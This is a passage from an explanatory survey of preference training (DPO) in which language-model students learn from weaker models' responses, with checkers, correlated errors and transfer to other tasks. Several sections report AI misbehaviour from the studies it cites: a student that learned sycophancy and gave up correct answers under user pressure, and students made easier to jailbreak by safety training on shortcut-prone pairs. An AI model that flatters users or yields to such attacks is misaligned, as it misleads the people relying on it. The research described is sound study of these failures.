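| Student | 0.81 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Chosen teacher | 0.59 | 0.81 | 70% |
| Rejected teacher | 0.31 | 0.95 | 60% |
| Student + chosen teacher | 1.40 | 1.40 | 75% |
| Student + chosen teacher − rejected teacher | 1.09 | 0.45 | 88% |

Both teachers are worse than the student, and moving the student towards either one lowers its accuracy. The difference between the teachers is (0.28, −0.14). Moving the student in that direction increases agreement and reduces error, because most of the error the teachers share cancels in the subtraction.

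The method fails if the rejected teacher errs in the opposite direction, with weights (0.31, −0.95). This teacher is still 60% accurate, but the difference becomes (0.28, 1.76). Adding that difference to the student strengthens the student's existing error and lowers its accuracy to 64%.

The theorem gives the general condition. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the ideal weights and those of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Let s measure how far the error in the teachers' difference lines up with the student's own error. A short enough training run improves the student if

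(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀s > 0.

The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. In the example, it is about 0.10 both when the teachers share their error and when their errors are opposed. The term α₀s is −0.07 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

With many weights, errors in random directions rarely line up, so s is usually small. If the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and the student is 80% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 weights.

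Language models' errors are not random, however, and models that learned from similar text probably share many of them. An error common to both teachers tends to cancel, but one that only the chosen teacher shares with the student gets stronger. The theorem explains how weak pairs can help, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a particular pair will. It also doesn't explain the two harmful Qwen pairings.

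### Attempts to repeat the result

Curci and colleagues obtained much worse results. They took a preference dataset in which a language model had judged responses from many models, and replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. The original data improved all six students they first tested. The new pairs made three of them worse, and the other three either did not change or improved much less than with the original data.

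For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the original data added 4.80 points on average, while size-labelled data from several model pairs averaged a loss of 0.14. Adding more generators, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most students, so the missing judge can't be the whole problem. Using only two generators also seems to do harm.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got good results with a larger set of small models in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, on each of three size-labelled pairs and then merged the adapters. Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points on reasoning tests, 2.1 more than with the best single pair. Training on the datasets one after another instead left the student worse than it was before training.

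The training setup can also determine whether such pairs help. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on pairs in which a Qwen3-32B response was preferred to a Qwen3-0.6B one. The student was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It scored lower after DPO than after SFT until the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among those parts. The same recipe had not caused this drop in an ordinary model.

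### Reasoning with and without checked answers

In mathematics, unchecked pairs can be compared more closely with checked ones. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on both kinds. In the checked pairs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions, and a verifier marked the chosen one right and the rejected one wrong. In the unchecked pairs, the chosen solution always came from s1-7B and the rejected one from s1-3B, both weaker models.

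DPO on either kind of pair improved the student by a similar amount. SFT on the chosen solutions helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but hurt when they came from s1-7B. Unchecked pairs can evidently match checked ones, but this doesn't isolate the value of checking, because the checked pairs contrast two attempts by one model while the unchecked pairs contrast two models of very different ability.

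Lee and colleagues next kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones, up to Nemotron-49B. Scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, barely changed, but scores on science and coding tests rose steadily. A judge model's ratings also showed a wider gap in reasoning quality between chosen and rejected solutions. On a five-point scale for how well each step followed from the last, the gap grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

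They attribute the out-of-domain gains to this wider gap, but the chosen solutions also improved. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, compared with 57.7 for the student, so some of the transfer may come from the stronger teacher rather than the contrast. Nemotron-8B's solutions already gave a gap of 2.01, almost as wide as the 49B model's, so a close comparison of those two sources could separate the two explanations.

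The ratings also helped select data. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The quality of individual steps was the most consistent criterion, although selecting by the quality of the overall strategy often gave the same pairs. At 1,000 pairs, the two selections overlapped by 87.1%.

### Preferring the wrong answer

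The most surprising experiment used solutions from a single model, Nemotron-4B, to 3,500 problems. Lee and colleagues built pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong answers and trained the same student on each:

| Chosen over rejected | Mathematics | Science and theorem questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Right over right | 71.9–73.0 | 56.72 |
| Wrong over right | 71.9–73.0 | 56.63 |
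| Wrong over wrong | 71.9 | 57.09 |
| No DPO | about 71.1 | about 56.7 |

Training on any of the four combinations improved the student's mathematics score over the untrained student's, even when the pairs ranked a wrong answer above a right one. The correct label gave the best score, but the best combination scored only 1.1 points higher than the worst.

Judging by the right-hand column, it may matter whether the rejected answer is wrong. Without DPO, the student's published scores on the two tests average about 56.7. DPO raised that average by roughly half a point when the rejected answers were wrong, and by almost nothing when they were right. These differences are too small to be conclusive without repeated runs.

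The mathematics results seem to conflict with Geng and colleagues' control, in which reversed labels did harm. If the effect of the label simply adds to a general effect of DPO, the average of the forward and reversed scores gives a rough estimate of the general effect. That average is 63.75 for Geng and colleagues, close to the starting score of 63.9. For Lee and colleagues it is between 72.45 and 73.0, or 1.3 to 1.9 points above the start. Reversing the labels had no larger an effect in the second study than in the first, but the second study's student improved with either labelling.

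Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That could explain why two right answers, or two wrong ones, make a useful pair. It doesn't explain the reversed pairs well, because wrong solutions should on average contain worse reasoning than right ones.

Part of the general gain may come from greater consistency, as in the SQL experiments without written reasoning. Lee and colleagues tested the student on randomly sampled answers. A student that usually favours the right answer would score higher if DPO strengthened its existing preferences, even if it learned nothing from the labels.

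Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from shortly before training levelled off, which may have added to the gain. Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes any method look a little better relative to the untrained student.

The two studies also differed in what reversal changed. Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs made the student prefer a weaker model's answers to its own, which reversed the preference on every difference between the two models. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote both solutions, so reversal changed little besides correctness.

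Training a student to prefer one model's responses over another's can have a very large effect on the student's habits where the two models differ. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 student trained to prefer Qwen3-32B responses over Qwen3-0.6B ones gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user 35% of the time. When the labels on the same responses were reversed, the rate was 0.6%.

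An improvement over the untrained student is therefore weak evidence that pass/fail labels work. A control trained on the same responses with reversed or shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from the labels. Neither the SENSE experiments nor ExCoT had this control. A comparison with continued SFT can't replace it, because continued SFT lacks the general effects of preference training.

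### The student as its own checker

Where no answer key exists, the student itself can supply the labels. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, used this approach to train Llama2-70b on solutions from three smaller models. They first fine-tuned the student on problems where its answer and the weaker model's agreed. They then built preference pairs in three steps:

1. Sample ten solutions from the student and find its most common final answer. Drop the problem if fewer than six agree.
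2. If the weaker model's answer differs from the majority, make its solution the rejected response and choose one of the student's majority solutions.
3. If the weaker model's answer matches the majority, make its solution the chosen response and reject one of the student's minority solutions.

In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weaker model left out the doubling and answered 15, while the student's majority answer was 25. Training on this pair of answers taught the student to avoid that mistake, although nobody had supplied the right answer.

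The researchers tried DPO and ORPO, a preference method with a built-in SFT term:

| Weaker model | GSM8K: before | DPO | ORPO | MATH: before | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 62.6 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-2b | 56.0 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 68.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

On GSM8K, where the student was already right more than half the time, every combination helped. On the harder MATH problems, DPO lowered all three scores, while ORPO raised them by 1 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. The student's majority vote is least reliable on hard problems. When most of the student's answers agree on a wrong one, the weaker model's correct solution can be labelled as the rejected response.

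With Llama2-7b as the weaker model, pairs made only from the student's own solutions lowered the student's GSM8K score by 0.2 points, while pairs that included the weaker model's solutions raised it by 3.6. Yang, Ma and Liu explain that a majority vote over the student's own answers only repeats the answers it already tends to give. The result supports using weaker models as a source of contrast, though the weaker model's solutions were sometimes the chosen ones as well as the rejected ones.

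### Weak models as judges

A weak model can also rank responses that other models wrote. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with 125 million and 0.5 billion parameters on a minority of the human labels in a preference dataset. These small annotators scored both responses in each remaining pair, and the higher score decided which was chosen. Training then weighted each pair by the annotator's confidence,

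C = 2σ(s_w − s_l) − 1,

where s_w and s_l are the two scores. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76 and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.10, so doubtful pairs hardly count.

The annotators agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. Even so, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with DPO averaged 75.6 with their weighted labels, 74.8 with their unweighted labels and 73.7 with human labels on the same pairs. A 13-billion-parameter OPT student averaged 60.3 with weighted labels, 57.9 with unweighted labels and 58.4 with human labels.

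These scores do not establish that weak judges are better than people. Each score is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained student's response higher than the same student's response after SFT alone. The SFT stage used the responses favoured by each set of labels, so the human-labelled and weakly labelled students had different starting points, and a student that starts out worse has more room to improve. The scores also come from single runs. The evidence is stronger for weighting labels by confidence, which beat leaving them unweighted in most comparisons, than for replacing human judgement.

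### What a checker still adds

A checker such as a unit test can often rank two attempts by the same model, which model size cannot do, so both halves of a pair can come from one model. Such pairs give the student fewer stylistic differences to learn instead of correctness, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the gain from correctness alone may be modest, at least for a student that already solves most of the problems.

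Checking also protects against labelling rules that prefer the worse response on some tasks. The larger of two models is usually better, but not at everything. Qwen2.5-3B resisted 57.6% of attempts to trick it into giving unsafe answers, compared with 71.1% for the 1.5B model. After training to prefer the 3B model's responses, Geng and colleagues' student fell from 90.1% to 74.7% on the same tests. They suspect the drop happened because the 3B model was less safe than the 1.5B. That can't be the only cause, since the student also fell, to 82.0%, with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was safer. A checker for database queries would not have caught this problem, because a checker covers only the property it tests.

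Checking should help most when signals that don't need a checker fail. Model size is a weak signal when two models have similar ability, and a student's majority vote is unreliable on problems it usually gets wrong. An executor can still identify the rare correct program on a hard problem, and it can keep correct programs out of the rejected responses. In Di and colleagues' mathematics experiments, keeping correct solutions out of the rejected responses determined whether DPO helped or harmed.

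## How a weaker model's systematic mistakes reach the student

A checker judges one output at a time, but a weaker model's mistakes often follow a pattern across outputs. A small model might repeatedly count the same customer more than once, or add unnecessary steps to its solutions. Some of these patterns remain in outputs that pass the check. The outputs that fail also matter, because they determine which mistakes training discourages and how much sound work it penalizes too.

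### When a strong student copies a weak one

The earliest evidence comes from Burns and colleagues' experiments, which used a weak supervisor and no checker. The trained students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy against correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 points of the performance gap, but finding that point requires correct labels.

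Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited data. They added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

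Another experiment tested what makes an error easy to copy. The student was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor was the same kind of classifier but read only part of that representation, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisor's labels. Students trained on this set became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

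This matters for checked pairs because the errors that get past a checker are rarely random. In the shop's original database, every query with `month <= 5` passes, so the student would train on the same mistake repeatedly.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically that a student that learns linearly from labels inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 1, and another has a squared error of 5, of which the student can represent 4. The first supervisor is less accurate but teaches the student better. The result does not cover fine-tuning a whole language model, and a large model could probably represent nearly any error a small one makes. Burns and colleagues' larger students still copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, so what a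 student can learn easily in a short training run probably matters more than what it could represent.

The overlap between the two models' mistakes also helps predict how much the student gains. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors. Students gained more on tasks where their predictions had differed more from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy, however, and it shrank to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap.

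Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that a copy of the student trained on correct labels got right. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly and got roughly three in ten wrong, as the supervisor had. On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the student answered 42.2% correctly. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though some of it may be ordinary variation between two training runs of the same model.

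### Bad steps in passing outputs

When a checker is used, the student copies the weaker model's mistakes mainly from the chosen responses. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much. One model-written solution correctly adds the gifts to get $45, but then says Betty needs 100 × 2 = $200 in total. Without using this figure, it halves 100 to get 50, subtracts 45 and answers $5. Because the answer is right, the solution passes the check, and the false step goes into the training data.

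Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied how such steps affect a student. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new math problems with solutions, and the researchers used SFT to train 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from a trained student, kept up to four different ones with the right final answer, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. This worked as well as training on twice as many problems with solutions from the stronger models, partly because the base model already gave the student's solutions higher probability and so had less need to memorize them.

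Adding more passing solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the student worse. Setlur and colleagues suspected that bad steps in the solutions were the cause and tested this by adding more. They collected steps after which the student usually reached a wrong answer and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. A student trained on these altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the solutions, and it often produced more such steps itself.

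That experiment used SFT, which trains the student to imitate everything in a passing solution. DPO gives some protection because a habit that appears equally often in passing and failing solutions mostly cancels out, but it still reinforces a bad step that is more common in the passing ones. Setlur and colleagues also found that DPO on ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions did not improve on SFT.

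They got better results by locating the step where a wrong solution failed:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions per problem from the student.
2. After each step, sample several continuations and estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer within five tries.
3. Find the first step at which this chance is lowest.
4. Make a correct solution the chosen response, and the wrong solution, cut off after that step, the rejected one.

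If the chances of success after each of four steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the third step lowers the chance by 0.7. The rejected response ends there, so the fourth step is not penalized. The first two steps are sound but are still partly penalized unless the chosen response begins in the same way. In the idealized version of the method, both responses share everything before the faulty step, so the shared part cancels out.

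This *per-step DPO* matched SFT on eight times as much data. By the researchers' fitted curves, that much more data removes only about 27% of a student's errors on GSM8K and 10% on the harder MATH. The method also raised accuracy by more than 6% for the student that had learned the inserted steps. Test errors on MATH fell further when the researchers applied the same search to passing solutions and rejected each one up to its weakest step. This directly addresses cases like Betty's.

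The estimates can be misleading when the student usually recovers from a bad step on the training problems, because the step then looks harmless and training may strengthen it. In a small path-finding task, per-step DPO did no better than SFT once the student had memorized its training data, because every step then seemed likely to succeed.

Setlur and colleagues tested this remedy only on the student's own failures. To apply it to a weaker model's failures, a developer would have to choose which model writes the continuations. The student seems the better choice, though this is untested, because there is little need to penalize a step from which the student can reach the right answer, even if the weaker model can't.

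A weaker model's passing responses can also be too similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by the same model had very similar structures, more so than programs by different models. Chosen responses from a single small model therefore show the student few ways to solve a problem, even if many of them pass.

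### Mistakes the weaker model does not make

Training against a rejected response discourages only the mistakes in that response. In the three-answer example, penalizing the weaker model's error moved most of the freed probability to the student's own error. How often this happens depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% expected by chance). Agreement was higher between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had little else in common. Across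 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Suppose a student gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a weaker model gets 50 wrong, including 18 of the student's 20. If both give the same wrong answer on 42% of those 18, only about 8 of the weaker model's 50 failures show a mistake that the student makes. Another 10 show a different mistake on a question the student also fails, and the other 32 are on questions the student already answers correctly. Twelve of the student's 20 mistakes therefore never appear as rejected responses in the training data.

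Mistakes that the weaker model shares with the student are useful in the rejected responses, because training then penalizes errors the student makes. They do harm in the chosen responses, because a shared mistake that passes the checker is reinforced in the student. Geng and colleagues' theorem has a similar condition, in which weak pairs do harm when their errors align with the student's.

Raw agreement can exaggerate how alike two models are, because almost every model picks certain wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. Across four illustrated pairs on GPQA, this share ranged from 2% to 47%, so averages hide large differences between pairs.

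When nearly all models give the same wrong answer, the answer key may be faulty instead. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models tested got wrong. At least 36 models chose the same wrong answer on only seven questions, and on six of those, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. It would be sensible to recheck the reference answer before using a failure that many models share.

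Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests different programs failed. If two programs fail 4 and 5 of 20 tests independently, they will share 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 failure on average. Programs from different models shared far more failures than they would have by chance, and programs from the same model shared even more. Some of the excess arises because certain tests are harder for every program. But the researchers also read the code and found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. A weaker model's failures may therefore cover more of a student's mistakes than a comparison of answers or failed tests suggests.

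Using rejected responses from several model families should cover more kinds of mistakes, though perhaps not many more. In Kim and colleagues' larger data set, sharing both a company and an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 14 percentage points, but models that shared neither still agreed far more often than chance would predict. Cai and colleagues showed that failures from Llama models can help Qwen students, but they did not pool failures from several weaker families. Curci and colleagues found that using more generators helped, but they did not use a checker to build their pairs, and the chosen responses changed along with the rejected ones.

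Comparing models also cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Li and Cai prove this by showing that if the true answer shifts by some amount and every model's error shifts by the opposite amount, the models' outputs stay the same. Finding a shared mistake requires correct labels, which a reliable checker supplies.

A developer could also filter the data by what the student still gets wrong, sampling a few of the student's answers to each prompt, running the checker, and dropping the prompts the student now solves reliably. The developer would need to repeat this as the student improves. Cai and colleagues found that failures to which the student assigned lower probability worked better, which suggests filtering the prompts rather than keeping only the failures that most resemble the student's own. Their results also suggest that the gains from better coverage may be limited, since much of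 the benefit of failed programs did not depend on the particular mistake.

### Telling the sources apart

When different models write the two sides of a pair, the student can take the stylistic shortcut that Curci and colleagues describe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found signs of this in safety training, where the aim was to make models refuse harmful requests. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 prompts and changed only how they built the pairs. They then tried to provoke harmful answers with 100 prompts and had GPT-4o judge the results. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded across the six students, so lower is better:

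| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The student's | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The student's | 55% |
| Best from six models of the student's size | Worst from the same six | 28% |
| Best from those six and five stronger models | Worst from the same 11 | 22% |
| The student's best | The student's worst | 14% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the last three rows. Pairs written entirely by the student gave the lowest attack rate for all six models. The published safety table has no scores from before DPO, so it does not show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the students less safe or only failed to make them safer.

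The student seems to have learned a shortcut when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, much faster than a student could plausibly learn to judge safety, and a simple classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. With the student's own pairs, the loss fell slowly and the classifier often failed.

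Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from a similar data set, in which people had selected the chosen responses and the student had written the rejected ones. Making the chosen and rejected responses equal in average length lowered attack success only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and matching the responses for relevance left it at 53%. Correcting one visible feature at a time may not be enough to hide the differences between two sources.

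The rows of the table also differ in how the chosen response was selected. In the first two, nobody checked that it was the safer one. Switching from GPT-4o pairs to the pool of 11 models, where a reward model selected the chosen response, cut attack success by 32 points. Using only the student's own responses cut it by another 8. Better labels may therefore account for more of the improvement than matching sources does, although a pool also weakens the shortcut, because the same model can supply either the chosen or the rejected response.

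Cai and colleagues' pairs offer a similar shortcut because they combine GPT-4o's programs with a small model's, yet training on them improved coding. The two results are compatible. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained on general prompts instead, the choice of source changed a student's average score on five standard benchmarks by at most two points. A developer who tests only coding or general knowledge could therefore miss a loss of safety.

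The most directly tested remedy is to take both responses in a pair from one source, but that direct test covers only the student's own responses with a reward model's labels. Even then the remedy does not always work, since training on pairs written by the student reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. A weaker model could also write both responses, as in Yang and colleagues' text-to-SQL data, but the pairs would then leave out the questions it never answers correctly.

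The classifier could also serve as a warning before training. Attack success was lowest when the classifier separated the two sides moderately well. Near-perfect separation suggested a shortcut, and very poor separation suggested that the pairs hardly differed in safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues used the classifier only to explain their results afterwards, not to select data.

### Rejecting work that was mostly sound

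A failed output can be a good answer to a slightly different question. In the shop example, the query with `month >= 5` fails for the question of who ordered in May, but it correctly answers who has ordered since the start of May. DPO lowers the query's probability for the first question. Because the student uses the same parameters for every prompt, this may also lower its probability for the second.

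In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term *boundary failures* for responses that meet only some of a prompt's requirements. They collected these failures by giving a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model prompts with several checkable requirements, such as writing in Chinese with exactly two bullet points. The model then corrected its own responses with hints from a Gemini model. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs, in which the correction was preferred to the failure.

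For some of the failures, Gemini also wrote a new prompt that the failed response would satisfy. Under the new prompt, the failure became the chosen response and the correction became the rejected one. The researchers excluded failures with factual errors, faulty logic or missing content, and 282 reversed pairs passed their checks. In a blind audit of 200 such pairs held out from training, human judges agreed with the reversed preference 99% of the time.

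After training on the ordinary pairs alone, the student was tested on 146 held-out cases. Under the original prompt, DPO's implied reward was higher for the correction in 99.3% of them, as intended. Under the new prompt, which made the failure the better response, the reward was higher for the failure in only 6.8%. Adding the reversed pairs raised that figure to 62.3%. Adding the same number of duplicated ordinary pairs left it at 6.8%, so the extra training alone did not cause the increase.

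DPO's implied reward is relative to the reference model, so 6.8% means that in the other cases training moved the student's preferences in the wrong direction under the new prompt, as one would expect if the penalty spreads between prompts. The student may still have preferred the right response in those cases.

The effects also appeared in ordinary use. Multi-IF tests whether a model follows instructions over three turns of conversation, in eight languages:

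| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 87.2 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| With reversed pairs, new prompts shuffled | 87.6 | 77.4 | 68.3 |
| With reversed pairs, matching new prompts | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

Training on ordinary pairs alone improved results on the first turn but worsened them later in the conversation. It also increased the average answer length on another instruction-following test from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 when training included the reversed pairs. Shuffling the new prompts, so that each reversed pair had a prompt meant for another, still recovered half of the difference on the third turn. Part of the benefit therefore comes from countering the ordinary pairs' penalty on failed responses, and the rest from showing the model prompts for which those responses would have been right.

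The problem may be milder for structured outputs such as queries. Wang, Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with function calls, in which a model fills in the arguments of a command. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the implied reward was already higher for the right call under the new prompt in 75.9% of cases, and adding reversed pairs raised this to 82.4%. Accuracy on complete calls hardly changed, rising from 86.0% to 86.9%.

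All of these failures came from the student. A weaker model's failures might contain fewer correct parts to preserve, since small models more often misunderstand the whole task, but the study did not test this. For SQL, a language model could write a question that the failed query does answer, and the pair could go into the training data in both directions. The executor could confirm that the query runs, but a person or another model would have to judge whether the new question fits it. Target-DPO preserves the correct parts of a program by penalizing only the faulty lines. This approach has been tested more thoroughly, although Wu and colleagues tested it on failures from GPT-4o, not a weaker model.

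## Transfer to tasks outside the training data

A penalty that spreads to other prompts, as it did in Wang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, can change how a student performs on tasks that its training data never covered. The change may be for better or worse. Researchers say that a student "generalizes" when it improves on any of the following, although they are very different achievements:

| What improves | Example for a student trained on GSM8K's school mathematics |
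|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | GSM8K problems held out from training |
| A new benchmark in the same field | Algebra questions from another collection |
| A different kind of task | Multiple-choice science questions |

Only the last is strictly out-of-domain, but papers use the label loosely. *OptProver* (2026), for example, trains a model to write formal proofs about optimization, then applies the label to ProofNet and MiniF2F, two collections of formal mathematics.

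### Why before-and-after scores are not enough

OptProver's training included a form of DPO. The trained model solved 31 ProofNet problems on the first attempt, up from 21, and did no worse on MiniF2F. Those scores reflect the whole training run, so we can't tell from them how much the rejected proofs contributed. The general benchmark scores of Yang and colleagues' text-to-SQL models have the same limitation.

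*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained on integration problems gained 5.8 points on a coding test, 5.0 on GPQA and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. The 95% confidence interval for the MMLU-Pro gain is 2.0 to 2.3 points. That gain is therefore unlikely to be noise, but the narrow interval does not rule out that the gain came entirely from correct solutions.

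A student may also score higher only because it has learned to format its answers as expected. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. The student's MMLU-Pro score fell from 9.2% to 1.1%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. A score of 1.1% probably means the scoring program could rarely find a valid answer in the student's output.

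A continued-SFT control removes much of this uncertainty. Cai and colleagues included one, and training on failures from most of their weaker models beat it on outside coding benchmarks, but the training data was also coding. Lee and colleagues trained on mathematics and found gains in science and coding, but their chosen solutions got better as the contrast between chosen and rejected solutions grew, so the contrast may not account for all of the gains.

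### An early test with wrong steps

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) tested all three kinds of generalization. Their student was Falcon2-11B, and their training data came from the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, which include step-by-step solutions. They first ran SFT on these solutions, then DPO on single steps. Each DPO prompt contained a question and the first few steps of its solution, and the chosen response was the correct next step.

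The simplest way to make a rejected step was to replace every digit in the correct one with a random digit. "12 boxes of 3 cups make 36 cups" might become "47 boxes of 8 cups make 15 cups". This required no weaker model. The alternative was to have a weaker model write the next step and use its output only as the rejected step.

Besides GSM8K, the researchers tested the student on AQuA, a set of harder algebra questions, and on the ARC science questions. The first two rows below have no DPO stage:

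| Source of rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| None (SFT only) | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| Altered digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Gemma-2B | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Llama-7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| The student after DPO on altered digits | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
| Llama-7B and altered digits | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |
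| The same mixture, three times as much | 56.48 | 30.31 | 77.70 |

Training on altered digits helped most on new problems of the same kind, where the student solved about 56 more of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems than before training. The gain on AQuA is less certain because the student answered only nine more of its 254 questions correctly. Accuracy on ARC did not change. On another unrelated task, joining the last letters of several words, accuracy rose from 16.67% to 18.67%.

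The study did not test continued SFT as a control. However, Lahlou and colleagues found that fewer passes of SFT gave better AQuA scores, so more SFT on the same steps probably would not have produced the gain on AQuA.

The researchers report that weaker models' steps are useful for ARC. With steps from Llama-7B, the student answered 11 more of the 1,172 questions correctly than before training (0.9 points), and with the largest mixture it answered 19 more (1.6 points). The standard error of a single score on this test is about 1.2 points, and the larger gain is also the best of nine versions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with AQuA as the training data, the weaker model's advantage disappeared: the student scored 76.88 on ARC with altered digits and 76.71 with Llama-7B's steps.

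The choice of weaker model seemed to matter, since Llama-7B's steps gave better results than Gemma-2B's on all three tests. Lahlou and colleagues suggest that larger weak models write more informative wrong steps, but the two models also differed in family and prompts. With three rejected steps for each correct one, Gemma's steps gave better results on AQuA (35.04, against 29.58 for Llama's) and slightly better results on ARC.

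These rows are also doubtful evidence about weaker models' mistakes. Nobody checked whether each step was wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that some were probably valid. Robust DPO, which allows for mislabelled pairs, did not help. They then altered the digits in the weaker models' steps too, and found this essential for good results on the other tasks. That makes most of the steps wrong, but it also replaces the weaker model's numerical mistakes with random ones, so the steps mainly keep its wording and its choice of what to do next.

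### Imitating wrong solutions

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a more surprising claim about transfer. Its experiments used SFT, with no preference pairs, to train students to imitate solutions that had failed a check. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers checked their final answers. They then trained one copy of each student on solutions that passed and another on an equal number that failed.

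The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks and on three broad tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH):

| Student | Mathematics: passes | Mathematics: failures | Broad tests: untrained | Broad tests: passes | Broad tests: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
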